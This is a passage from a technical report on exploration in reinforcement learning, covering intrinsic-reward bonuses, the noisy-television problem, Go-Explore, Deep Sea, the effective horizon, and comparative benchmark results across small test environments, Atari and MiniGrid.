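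These skills need not cover the environment. If each skill stops at a different spot in the first room, the discriminator can identify them all and the agent has no reason to leave. Kayal and colleagues found this bias in small grid worlds, where DIAYN prioritised distinguishable behaviours over visiting states evenly. DIAYN's reward can also conflict with the task's, so they trained the skills on the intrinsic reward alone before fine-tuning the agent on the task.

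### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows a new random image at every step, because it can't learn to predict the next image. Suppose, for example, that a model learns to predict tosses of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, by minimising its squared error. Its best prediction is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. The agent earns nothing in a corridor it has learned to predict, so it earns more reward by tossing the coin than by walking on. The problem has been known since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first curiosity rewards, and *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls it the "couch-potato" issue.

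Burda and colleagues did not notice the effect in their large-scale experiments on games, so they built an environment to produce it. Their maze had nine rooms, with the only task reward in the room furthest from the start. They added a television and an action that changed its channel. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. They also point out that the error persists in the same way without true randomness if the model is too simple or the agent cannot see what causes an event.

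ICM can resist the distraction of a noisy television if the agent doesn't control it. The images then don't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so the features can leave them out. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this protection fails once the agent has a remote control. A sudden change of image then shows that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to include the screen. The method in *Latent World Models* instead trains the features of successive frames to be similar. Random images then get roughly the same features, which are easy to predict.

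RND's target is a fixed function of what the agent sees, so its predictor f̂ can learn the right outputs for heads and tails, and its error on the coin falls towards zero. But if every image is new, f̂ keeps receiving inputs it wasn't trained on, and its error can stay high. Counting whole images also fails here because each image has a count of 1.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several bonuses on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same 200-pixel image, while each cell in the right half showed a new random one at every visit. The agent started on the border and trained a model to predict the image in each cell. After 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the learnable left half was as follows, over five runs:

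| Intrinsic reward | Error on learnable cells (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the image | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Drop in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

The two RND agents differed only in their networks' inputs. The agent that used positions was not drawn to the noise, because positions repeat even when images do not.

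The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. A cell's count rises with each visit, whatever its screen shows, and *How to Stay Curious* reports that count-based agents reliably avoided noisy televisions in other small grid worlds. Bhaskara and Wang point out that counts spread visits over all cells, learnable or not. That cannot be the whole explanation, because random actions also took the agent into both halves and left a much lower error. RND on positions, which works much like a soft count, also did better than visit counts. The result may therefore depend on how this agent learned from its counts.

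The oldest remedy is to reward progress instead of error. The agent compares its error on a transition before and after a learning update, and the difference should average about zero on pure noise. But a single comparison is very noisy, and in the grid this bonus did worse than random actions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) therefore train a second network to estimate the previous model's expected error, and subtract the current model's error from that estimate. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a network to estimate the error that will remain after learning, and subtracts that estimate from the current error. On a random cell the two are nearly equal, so the bonus disappears. Their agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level. They have tested the method only on this grid.

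Ensemble disagreement stops rewarding the television for a different reason. After enough coin tosses, every model predicts 0.5, so the variance across models goes to zero even though the outcome stays unpredictable. This takes several models and a lot of data, and Hou and colleagues object that such agents waste many samples on noise before their estimates settle. A state-entropy bonus can reward watching the television if its embedding keeps the random pixels, since each new image may then lie far from the earlier ones. DIAYN has no reason to seek out random images as such, because they do not reveal which skill the agent is using.

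### Novelty within an episode and over all of training

A lifelong bonus measures novelty against everything the agent has experienced in training. Once a room is familiar, its bonus disappears permanently. This keeps the agent from repeating itself, but it also removes any reward for crossing familiar rooms to reach the unexplored ones behind them. An episodic bonus starts with an empty memory in each episode, so every room is new again. This encourages the agent to visit many rooms in each episode, but the bonus never fades over training, so the agent can keep earning it by repeating the same route.

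Episodic memory can also correct other bonuses. RIDE rewards the agent for changing its surroundings, measured as the distance between the features before and after a step. On its own, this would reward an agent for opening and closing a door forever, so RIDE divides the distance by √N_ep(s′), where N_ep counts visits within the episode. E3B extends episodic counts to continuous features:

r = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI

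The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number. The bonus is large when the features point in a direction that those earlier states have not covered. If each state has its own feature, the formula reduces to 1/(N + λ), an ordinary count bonus.

Never Give Up multiplies the two kinds of novelty:

r = (1/√N_ep(s)) × min{max{α, 1}, L}

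Here α is a lifelong novelty factor based on the RND error, and L is an upper limit, for example 5. N_ep is a pseudo-count that depends on how close the current features are to others from the same episode. The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM. In a familiar room with α = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit of an episode and 0.5 on the fourth. In a room the agent has not visited in any earlier episode, with α = 4, the bonuses are 4 and 2. Because the second factor never drops below 1, lifelong novelty can increase the episodic bonus but cannot remove it.

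Designers must also choose whether bonuses earned after an episode ends count towards the return. Burda and colleagues argue in their paper on RND that they should. Otherwise, an agent attempting a difficult jump towards a secret room would lose all future bonuses if it failed, and might become too cautious to try. They count task rewards only until the episode ends, because otherwise the agent could repeatedly collect an easy reward near the start and then end the game on purpose. Their agent learns separate value functions for the two returns and adds them.

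### Bonuses that come too late, and returning before exploring

An agent receives a novelty or curiosity bonus only after it has reached a new state. Optimism, as in the rule of Rashid and colleagues, makes an action attractive before the agent has tried it. A curious agent that estimates the value of an unopened door as 0 may pass the door for thousands of steps, even though the room behind it would earn the full bonus.

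Agents with a learned model of the environment can narrow this gap. Keller and colleagues' agents train their exploration policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, using bonuses computed on those sequences. Such an agent can head for a place because it predicts novelty there, as long as its model can generate something like that place.

Even a bonus that works can lead the agent away from an area it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose the agent starts between two long corridors, explores forty rooms of the left one, and then happens to enter the right one, where new bonuses draw it onward. Room 41 on the left is still new, but to reach it the agent must cross forty rooms that now give almost no bonus, and its network may no longer produce the behaviour that took it through them. This is called detachment, because the agent has lost its connection to the edge of what it had explored. Episodic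 bonuses help somewhat, since they reward the agent for crossing the forty rooms again.

Derailment occurs when an agent that explores by adding random actions also adds them while returning to a promising state, and so fails to reach it. If the route takes 100 precise steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it in only 0.6% of attempts.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore (2019) to solve both problems. The algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouped into cells, for example by shrinking each game image to a few coarse pixels. For each cell it stores a way to get back there. It then repeats four steps:

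1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has rarely chosen.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route when it finds a better one.

The archive prevents detachment because room 41's neighbour stays on the list however long the agent spends elsewhere. Returning without random actions prevents derailment. In a simulator, the algorithm can restore a saved state, and in a deterministic environment it can replay the stored actions. Where neither is possible, as with most robots, the agent needs a policy trained to reach a given cell. Routes found in a deterministic simulator tend to be brittle, so the original method adds a second phase that trains a policy to reproduce them under random disturbances.

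Go-Explore depends heavily on how it defines cells. If cells are too coarse, a room with the key and the same room without it may share a cell, and the algorithm can discard necessary progress. If cells are too fine, the archive fills up with trivial variations, and a noisy television could keep adding new cells indefinitely.

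## What makes an environment hard to explore?

The difficulty of an environment depends partly on the agent. A noisy television, for example, traps some agents but not others. But some features make exploration harder for almost every agent. Yasui identified six of them, three involving rewards and three involving how actions lead from state to state, and designed a small test environment around each. Zhao reused the six environments with some settings changed. In Zhao's versions, the discount factor is 0.99 and the best policy has a value of about 1 from the start. Several also have an easy but poor policy with a value of about 0.01 or less.

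### Three difficulties with rewards

When rewards have high variance, the same action in the same place can give very different rewards. VarianceWorld is a corridor about 20 steps long, and the agent starts in the middle. The left end always gives a reward of about 0.011. The right end gives 11.1, 5.5, 0.55, −0.55 or −11.1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.1. The right end is better on average, but its reward is negative on 40% of visits. Its rewards vary so much that the agent needs about 180 visits before its average for the right end is typically two standard errors above the reward on the left, so it must keep going back even if its first visits go badly.

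Antishaping has a misleading reward. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor about 200 steps long and receives a tiny reward at each step, which shrinks as it moves right. To succeed, it must continue to the right end despite this decline. The reward there is 7.452, worth about 1 after discounting over 200 steps, while staying at the start forever is worth 0.0055. Zhao notes that an agent that generalises aggressively may extrapolate the downward trend and never check the far end. Yasui describes a harder variant in which the far end gives its large reward only rarely, so an agent that reaches it may need many visits to learn that the trip is worthwhile.

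Sparse MountainCar gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it must first back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. The best policy takes about 120 steps, but an agent acting randomly can take around 50,000 to first reach the goal. In the ordinary version, every step gives a reward of -1, and a greedy agent solves the task without any exploration strategy. The negative rewards make its initial value estimates of 0 optimistic, so it keeps trying new actions. Yasui concludes that the hills are not what makes the task hard. In the sparse version, everything the agent has tried looks equally worthless, so it must search without any sign of progress.

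### Three difficulties with transitions

In WindyJump, movements are unpredictable. The agent again starts in the middle of a corridor, with a small reward at the left end and a pit beyond the right end. In the windy right half, an attempt to step right moves the agent anywhere from 10% of the corridor's length backwards to 12.5% forwards. If it barely passes the right end, it falls into the pit and loses up to about 15, while the longest jump earns nearly 38. The best policy is to move right every time, but even this sometimes ends in the pit. The agent must try the whole route often enough to learn that it is worthwhile on average.

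AlpineSki has antagonistic transitions, which make some states much harder to reach than others. The agent is a skier who starts at the left end of a ridge and at each step can either traverse right or ski down, which ends the episode. Skiing down gives a reward of 0.01 almost everywhere, but 1.22 at the far right, which takes about 20 traverses in a row to reach. Yasui contrasts this with RiverSwim, an older test environment in which a current often pushes the agent back. In AlpineSki, traversing always works, but a single random descent along the way ends the attempt.

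Hypercube has a large state-action space. The agent starts at the centre of a three-dimensional cube, about ten steps from each face, and must reach a corner. Counted in whole steps, the cube has 21³ = 9,261 positions, but a direct route to a corner takes only about 30 steps, so an agent that tries to visit every position will waste most of its time. The agent earns 0.000081 per step while it touches one face, 0.009 while it touches two, and 1.245 when it reaches a corner. One step at two faces is worth more than staying at one face forever, so the agent should always move on to another face. Yasui notes that the symmetry makes the task easier than its size suggests, since the agent can reach any of the eight corners to succeed.

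These environments do not separate the difficulties perfectly. Zhao acknowledges that most of them have areas without reward, and the 0.01 reward for skiing down early in AlpineSki is slightly misleading.

### Deep Sea

Deep Sea combines misleading reward with antagonistic transitions by design. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, either to the left or to the right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1.

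To open the chest, the agent must move right at all N steps. A single move to the left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode. Each of these moves to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, while moving left gives 0, so an agent that follows immediate rewards goes left. Which of the agent's two actions moves it right varies from cell to cell, so it has to learn the correct action separately in each cell on the path.

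An agent that chooses actions at random opens the chest with probability 2^−N, which is about one in a million at N = 20 and one in 10¹⁵ at N = 50. The penalty for moving right makes ε-greedy exploration even less likely to succeed. Once an agent with ε = 0.1 has learned that moving left is better in some cell, it moves right there only 5% of the time.

Now suppose the agent knows how the grid works but not what the buttons do or what is in the chest. If it gives treasure and bomb equal odds, the chest has an expected value of 0, and a greedy agent never accepts the penalty for going there. An agent that also values information, but only what it can learn from its next action, also fails. Once it knows what both buttons do in the first cell, pressing "right" there teaches it nothing immediately and still carries a penalty.

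Deep exploration takes into account where an action will put the agent and what it could learn from there. An optimistic agent does this in Deep Sea by assuming that the chest holds treasure. It moves right in every cell whose buttons it knows, then guesses which button moves right in the first cell it doesn't know. If it guesses wrong, it misses the chest, but it has learned that cell's buttons and can get past it next time. Since the agent learns the buttons of at least one more cell in every episode, it needs at most about N episodes, which for N = 20 is about 20 instead of a million.

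A posterior sampling agent that keeps one hypothesis per episode acts as if the chest holds treasure in half of its episodes and a bomb in the other half, so it needs about 2N steps to reach the chest. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, its chance of reaching the chest in an episode would fall back to about 2^−N.

These figures depend on how much the agent already knows about the grid, and a neural network usually starts out knowing far less. But the difference also appears in practice. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) compared three neural-network agents on grids of up to 50 rows, and only Bootstrapped DQN continued to learn well as the grids grew.

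### When random exploration is enough

Deep Sea shows how badly random exploration can fail, yet many successful agents explore in little more than a random way. Foster and Rakhlin left open how much deliberate exploration matters in practice. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, offer a way to tell which environments need it. Their measure, the effective horizon, is based on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It builds a plan one action at a time for a deterministic environment:

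1. From the end of the current plan, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average, add its first action to the plan, and start again from step 1.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues write A^k × m as A^H, which gives the definition

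H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

where m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Suppose there are four actions, episodes last 100 steps, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 64. Since 64 = 4³, H is at most 1 + 3 = 4, and GORP needs 100² × 4⁴, or about 2.6 million steps. In the worst case, an agent may have to try about half of all action sequences, which would take around 10⁶² steps.

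If only one sequence of T actions earns any reward, H is about T and random exploration has little chance of finding it. If each step along the right path earns a reward of 1, H hardly depends on T. H is just as low if the environment gives all those rewards at the end, because GORP compares total returns. The difficulty of exploration therefore depends on whether a good first action leads to better results on average when the agent then acts at random, and a long delay before the reward is not enough to make exploration hard.

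In a Deep Sea environment with 20 rows and a chest that holds treasure, an agent that moves right once and then acts at random reaches the chest about once in 500,000 attempts. This adds about 0.000002 to its average return, far less than the 0.0005 penalty for the first move, so moving left has the higher average return. GORP would have to look at least 13 moves ahead to rank moving right higher.

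To test the measure on environments that people use, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They worked out every state and transition, in some cases for tens of millions of states, and limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. They then trained DQN and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on each MDP for five million steps. PPO is a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

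In 104 of the 155 environments, the action with the best average result under random play was always an optimal action. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). The worst-case formula can greatly overestimate how many training steps an algorithm needs. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it gives about 10²⁵ training steps and the effective horizon gives a bound of about 180 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

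The effective horizon also ranked the environments by difficulty better than the older measures. Its rank correlation with the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the best older measure. A cutoff on its predicted number of steps correctly classified 86% of environments as solved or unsolved for both algorithms. The best older measure reached only 75% for PPO, but two older measures reached 85% for DQN. These percentages are somewhat inflated because they use the cutoff that worked best on the same environments.

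The effective horizon did less well at predicting how adding extra rewards to guide the agent would change training time in MiniGrid. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, where an older measure reached 0.70. Calculating the effective horizon also usually requires a complete table of the environment, which rules out most realistic tasks.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to environments with chance events, where an agent can't replay a fixed plan because the same actions may lead to different states. Their algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it trains a neural network to estimate the results of random play and improves those estimates by looking a few steps ahead. They tested it on versions of the BRIDGE environments in which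 each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of these, choosing the action with the best average result under random play achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

Both studies suggest that random exploration is often enough in popular benchmarks. But many of these benchmarks are games whose scores reward partial progress, so they provide little evidence of how often it is enough elsewhere.

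### Hidden information, new layouts, changing rules and traps

GORP relies on three conditions that most small test environments share: the agent sees the full state, every episode takes place in the same world, and failure at worst ends the episode. Exploration becomes harder when any of these conditions does not hold.

Under partial observability, the agent receives only part of the information about the state. Yasui gives the example of a gardening robot whose only sensors are on its own body. If two flower beds look the same to the robot, it may mistake an unvisited one for one it has already checked. It needs a memory of where it has been, which exploration alone cannot provide. In another test by Osband and colleagues, the agent sees a signal at the first step and must choose the matching action at the last. Bootstrapped DQN, which did well in Deep Sea, had no working memory and learned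 nothing when the episode was longer than one step.

A procedurally generated environment has a new layout in every episode. If a key, a door and a goal can each be in any of 20 rooms, there are 8,000 possible arrangements, so a memorised route is of little use. The agent has to learn a way of searching that works in rooms it has never seen. The effective horizon does not measure this difficulty, because it does not account for what an agent can carry over from one state to similar ones.

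Rules that change without notice make old knowledge unreliable. Suppose that in the bandit whose arms pay out 60% and 40% of the time, the worse arm improves to 90% after 1,000 steps. A greedy agent that has settled on the 60% arm never finds out. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 will have pulled the other arm about 50 times before the change, and it needs about 34 more pulls to raise that arm's average above 0.6. At one exploratory pull every 20 steps, this takes nearly 700 steps. The agent can notice the change only because it kept exploring when that looked wasteful. It would adapt sooner if it gave recent rewards more weight.

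A trap is a state from which the agent cannot recover what it has lost. The bomb in Deep Sea is not a trap, because the environment resets at the next episode. Without resets, trying every action once is dangerous. An agent that tries 100 unknown actions, each with a 1% chance of leading to a trap, avoids them all only 37% of the time. More exploration does not help, because the agent learns which action leads to a trap by falling into it. If it must choose between two identical-looking doors and one leads to a trap, no exploration strategy can give it better than even odds of avoiding the trap. It needs other information, such as a warning or experience from a simulator where it can fail safely.

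## Which strategies do well in which environments?

Yasui and Zhao both tested many exploration strategies in their six small environments and reached different conclusions. In Yasui's thesis, one method did well in almost all of them. A year later, Zhao found no method that did, and with neural networks, a baseline with no added exploration strategy performed best. Much of the difference between their results comes from how the agents represent what they see, which also matters a great deal in larger environments.

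### Neural networks in six small environments

Zhao counts 13 exploration methods in the study. Testing each with a range of settings, on agents that use either a neural network or simpler linear features, gave 11,648 configurations and, over six environments, 69,888 experiments. Zhao repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds, for a total of about 2.1 million training runs. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and only the reward from the last 50,000 was scored. The scores are medians over the 30 runs, using the settings that worked best in each environment. A score of 1 is roughly the reward of a near-optimal policy.

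The main comparison has eight agents. Six add an exploration strategy to Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values and acts greedily by default. The strategies are ε-greedy, noisy networks, a count bonus, RND, optimistic starting values and Bootstrapped DQN with random priors. The other two agents are baselines: plain greedy Q-learning and an actor-critic agent, which adjusts a randomised policy directly with the help of a learned value function.

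With neural networks, no agent averaged 75% of the best reward over the six environments. Four averaged more than half, and the actor-critic baseline came first. The count bonus barely improved on greedy Q-learning, and Bootstrapped DQN did worse. Only two of the neural-network methods that were new at the time matched or slightly beat ε-greedy.

The averages hide large differences between environments. In Antishaping, the corridor with a misleading reward, most methods found a near-optimal policy, although their worst runs earned no reward. Noise hurt performance there, and both ε-greedy and noisy networks did worse than plain greedy Q-learning. In Sparse MountainCar, ε-greedy and noisy networks were the only agents that did fairly well, and most of the others earned almost no reward.

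ε-greedy did well in AlpineSki, which surprised Zhao, who had expected random noise to ruin the 20 or so traverses in a row that success requires. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes its non-greedy action in 5% of steps. If traversing is the greedy action, the agent completes 20 traverses in a row in 36% of episodes, so it succeeds many times over 500,000 steps. If skiing down is the greedy action, each traverse has a probability of only 5%, and the agent will practically never make 20 in a row. The outcome may therefore depend on which action happens to be greedy early on.

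Bootstrapped DQN's last place is also surprising, given its success in Deep Sea. According to Zhao, the agent soon switches to another network in Deep Sea because episodes there have a fixed length, but an agent stuck in one of Zhao's environments may never switch. Drawing a new network at every step raised the agent's score sharply in AlpineSki, Antishaping and Sparse MountainCar, but lowered it in VarianceWorld, the corridor with highly variable rewards.

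Zhao's main results score agents only on the last tenth of the run, which helped ε-greedy and noisy networks. Most methods earned about the same share of the best possible reward over the whole run as in its last tenth. These two were the main exceptions, because they improved slowly and did much worse when every step counted. If mistakes during training matter, they should rank lower than they do in Zhao's main results.

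### How features, tuning and scoring change the ranking

Yasui tested twelve exploration methods and two baselines, all with linear features, and used 72 runs for each setting. In the pure-exploration setting, agents trained for 500,000 steps. Yasui then froze their policies, switched off exploration where possible, and measured the reward over another 100,000 steps.

The best method was Upper Confidence Least Squares, or UCLS. It learns one set of weights to estimate action values and another to estimate their uncertainty. It then acts greedily on the value plus a multiple of the uncertainty, with an extra allowance for features it has rarely encountered. Yasui writes in the abstract that UCLS performed well in every environment, but describes its performance in VarianceWorld as mixed in the detailed results and concludes that no method did very well in all six. A second version of UCLS,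 which draws random values as in Thompson sampling, failed in AlpineSki.

UCLS works only with linear features, so Zhao could not include it in the comparison of neural networks. When Zhao ran it with linear features, it found near-optimal or good policies in every environment except Hypercube, the large cube with rewards at its corners. The two theses' results for UCLS therefore largely agree.

The linear features in both studies come from tile coding, which lays several slightly offset grids over the state space. Each state activates one cell in each grid, and its value is the sum of those cells' weights. If each grid divides a corridor into eight cells, an update at one position affects only positions within about an eighth of the corridor's length. In a neural network, an update can change values anywhere. The network also has to learn useful features while the agent is exploring, whereas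 tile coding provides them from the start.

Every agent in Zhao's main comparison except noisy networks did much better with tile coding than with a neural network. When Zhao fed tile-coded inputs into neural networks in Sparse MountainCar, the actor-critic agent went from almost no reward to about three quarters of the near-optimal amount, but RND and Bootstrapped DQN got worse. Zhao suggests that simpler inputs can remove the signals these two strategies use to explore, because RND's prediction errors are small even in unvisited places and the bootstrapped networks agree too much.

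Results with tile coding depend heavily on tuning. The results so far used each agent's best settings for each environment. When Zhao required a single setting for all six, the linear agents did far worse. Greedy Q-learning earned nothing in Sparse MountainCar, and even the strongest linear agents, including UCLS, scored high in at most three environments. The neural-network agents' scores dropped less. Noisy networks' scores did not drop at all, and they were the only agent to match or beat greedy Q-learning in every environment. The best choice of agent therefore depends on whether the user can tune it thoroughly for one task. Yasui adds that efficient exploration saves little if someone has to run an agent hundreds of times to find good settings.

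The results also depend on how each thesis scores its agents. Yasui scored a frozen final policy, which can get stuck permanently. In VarianceWorld, nearly all of Yasui's methods had a substantial share of runs in which the final policy never finished an episode. Zhao's agents kept learning during scoring, so they could still correct such an error, but any random actions they took counted against their scores.

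None of this explains the results on AlpineSki, where Yasui's ε-greedy and actor-critic agents learned to ski down immediately for the small reward, while Zhao's did well. Yasui had turned off ε-greedy's random actions during testing, which should have helped that agent. Features cannot fully explain the difference, because Zhao's actor-critic agent did even better with tile coding than with a neural network. Zhao had also recalibrated the environments, tried a second optimiser for the linear agents, and widened the search range whenever the best setting lay at its edge. Any of these changes might be responsible, but neither thesis identifies the cause.

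In Yasui's experiments, agents that acted on inflated values, such as UCLS or Q-learning with optimistic starting values, tended to do better than agents that added a bonus to the reward. In Sparse MountainCar, the agents with count or RND bonuses reached the goal about as often as an agent that acted entirely at random. IEQL+, which combines optimistic starting values with a count bonus, performed like the bonus methods in four of the six environments. Yasui suspects that the bonus distracts an agent that would otherwise have explored well, and generally recommends against bonuses that fade with experience. Zhao's neural-network version of the same combination performed about as well as optimistic starting values alone.

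### Bonuses in Atari games

Exploration bonuses became known for doing well in video games. On many screens of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several dangers before scoring any points, so an agent that explores at random rarely gets a reward. Researchers therefore often developed and tuned bonuses on this one game.

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) gave an early sign that bonuses could also do harm. It compared prediction-error bonuses with ε-greedy, softmax and a form of Thompson sampling on 14 Atari games. Agents with bonuses learned significantly faster than ε-greedy overall but scored lower in Q\*bert. The paper's explanation is that the prediction model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus.

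Later papers were hard to compare because they used different learning algorithms, training lengths and games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues therefore trained every agent with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow (a stronger descendant of DQN), for 200 million game frames. They tested pseudo-counts, ICM, RND, noisy networks and plain ε-greedy. They tuned every method except noisy networks on Montezuma's Revenge, then used the same settings in the other games.

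On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of the three bonuses, matched the newer ones and reached about 5,000. Each method scored higher than in its original paper, mostly because the original agents used weaker versions of DQN.

The advantage did not carry over to the other five games that researchers had classified as hard to explore. The bonuses brought no clear gain over ε-greedy in Freeway, Solaris, Venture and Private Eye, and ε-greedy scored much higher in Gravitar. Researchers had classified the games this way because an ordinary DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration could not score well in them. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that some of the later progress credited to the bonuses may have come from better learning algorithms.

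They also used five games from the original Atari training set, four of which are easy to explore. Pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in every game except Seaquest. RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but did not beat it. Noisy networks, which leave the reward unchanged, matched or beat ε-greedy in every game, which made them the most consistent method overall despite a limited score on Montezuma's Revenge. A bonus helps little in an easy game, because the agent finds the rewards anyway, but it still changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

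The comparison is biased against the bonuses. Their settings came from Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, and a smaller bonus coefficient might have done less damage in easy games. The RND agent also lacked some techniques from the original method that Burda and colleagues had found critical to its performance, and other researchers had begun to train agents for ten times as long. With five runs per method, small differences mean little. The results still show that a bonus tuned on Montezuma's Revenge may fail to help, or even hurt, in other games. According to Zhao, a later version of the study covered the whole Atari collection and again found that the bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in easy games.

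### The same rooms as symbols and as images

Atari games differ from each other in so many ways that it is hard to say why a bonus works in one and fails in another. Kayal and colleagues kept the tasks almost the same and changed what the agent saw. They used four MiniGrid environments, in which the agent moves through small rooms and earns a reward only at the end of the task:

- Empty is a single room with a goal in the opposite corner.
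- FourRooms places the agent and the goal at random in four connected rooms.
- RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door before a blue one.
- DoorKey requires it to pick up a key, unlock a door and then walk to the goal.

In one version, the agent received a 7 × 7 grid of codes for the objects in front of it (147 numbers). In the other, it received a small colour image of the same area (9,408 numbers). Every agent used PPO and trained for 40 million frames, with five runs each. Plain PPO was the baseline, and the other agents added a count bonus, ICM, a policy entropy bonus, or DIAYN.

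With the grid codes, the count bonus was best in all four environments. In the large version of DoorKey, it learned to fetch the key and had the highest return, while plain PPO, the entropy bonus and DIAYN struggled. ICM also learned well but more slowly, which Kayal and colleagues attribute to the two extra models it has to train.

With images, the count bonus did poorly in most environments. The agent counted the codes that SimHash assigned to the images, and these codes did not reliably distinguish images that differed in important details, such as whether the agent was carrying the key. ICM also failed outside the empty room. The entropy bonus does not need to recognise states, and it had a slight lead in FourRooms and in a smaller version of DoorKey, where it reached the goal in several runs. It was therefore more robust than the other bonuses, but far from reliable.

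Counting may be less weak on images than its drop in performance from grid codes implies. Kayal and colleagues reused the settings from the grid codes without retuning them for images, and they did not try better ways of representing the images before counting them. They also tested only one bonus of each kind.

DIAYN generally had the lowest returns, and after its skill training it did worse than plain PPO on both kinds of input. It spent the first 25 million frames learning ten skills without any task reward and the remaining 15 million learning the task. In the empty room, plain PPO first found the goal after about 15,000 frames on average. An agent that started from DIAYN's skills took about a million, although this varied greatly between runs. In DoorKey, DIAYN never reached the goal during skill training. In FourRooms, however, it found the goal during skill training, sooner than any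 other method did. Kayal and colleagues suggest that skills may be useful in an environment with several similar rooms.

With grid codes, DIAYN's agents also had the highest coverage of positions and observations in most of the environments, but the lowest returns, because they visited many places without learning the order the task required. The entropy bonus had a related weakness in DoorKey. Its agents first found the reward sooner than ICM's did but took longer to reach it a third time, so a strategy that is good at finding a reward can still leave the agent slow to learn how to reach it again.

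### When every episode has a new layout

Three of the four MiniGrid environments change from one episode to the next, so it may matter whether a bonus compares a state with the current episode (an episodic bonus) or with all of training (a lifelong bonus). Kayal and colleagues cite two studies of this question. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that episodic bonuses matter more than lifelong ones in procedurally generated environments such as MiniGrid. Henaff and colleagues (2023) found that in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, episodic bonuses tended to do better when the episodes had little in common, while lifelong bonuses were effective when they had more in common.

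This fits the way the two bonuses work. When a key is hidden somewhere new in every episode, the agent has to search familiar-looking rooms again, and only an episodic bonus rewards that. When the dungeon never changes, searching the same empty rooms again is wasted effort.

Kayal and colleagues succeeded with a lifelong count bonus, but this does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' results. Kayal and colleagues did not test an episodic bonus, which might have done even better. Their agent also counted views of the 7 × 7 area in front of it, and many such views recur across layouts, so the episodes may have had enough in common for a lifelong count to work.

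Laskin and colleagues studied a different use of intrinsic rewards in their Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Their agents first practised controlling simulated bodies without any task reward, and the benchmark then measured how quickly they learned specific tasks. Kayal and colleagues point out that this tests how well the agents adapt. An agent that has learned to move well may adapt quickly even if its intrinsic reward would do little to help it find a hidden task reward.

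### Results by type of environment

The table below combines these comparisons with results from earlier in the report. "Did well" is relative to the other methods in the same study, and a dash means that none of these studies has good evidence. Most rows cover a single difficulty, but real tasks often combine several. Yasui notes that the six difficulties can occur in 63 combinations, 57 of which involve two or more, and leaves their interactions to future work.

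| Environment | Did well | Did poorly | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly variable rewards (VarianceWorld) | UCLS, optimistic starting values and actor-critic, none of them consistently | Most others, including counts, RND and ε-greedy | Yasui |
| Misleading reward (Antishaping), linear features | UCLS, optimistic starting values | ε-greedy, noisy networks | Yasui |
| The same, neural networks | Most methods, but with some runs at zero | ε-greedy, noisy networks, RND | Zhao |
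| Sparse reward (Sparse MountainCar), linear features | ε-greedy, UCLS, optimistic starting values, actor-critic | Counts, RND | Yasui |
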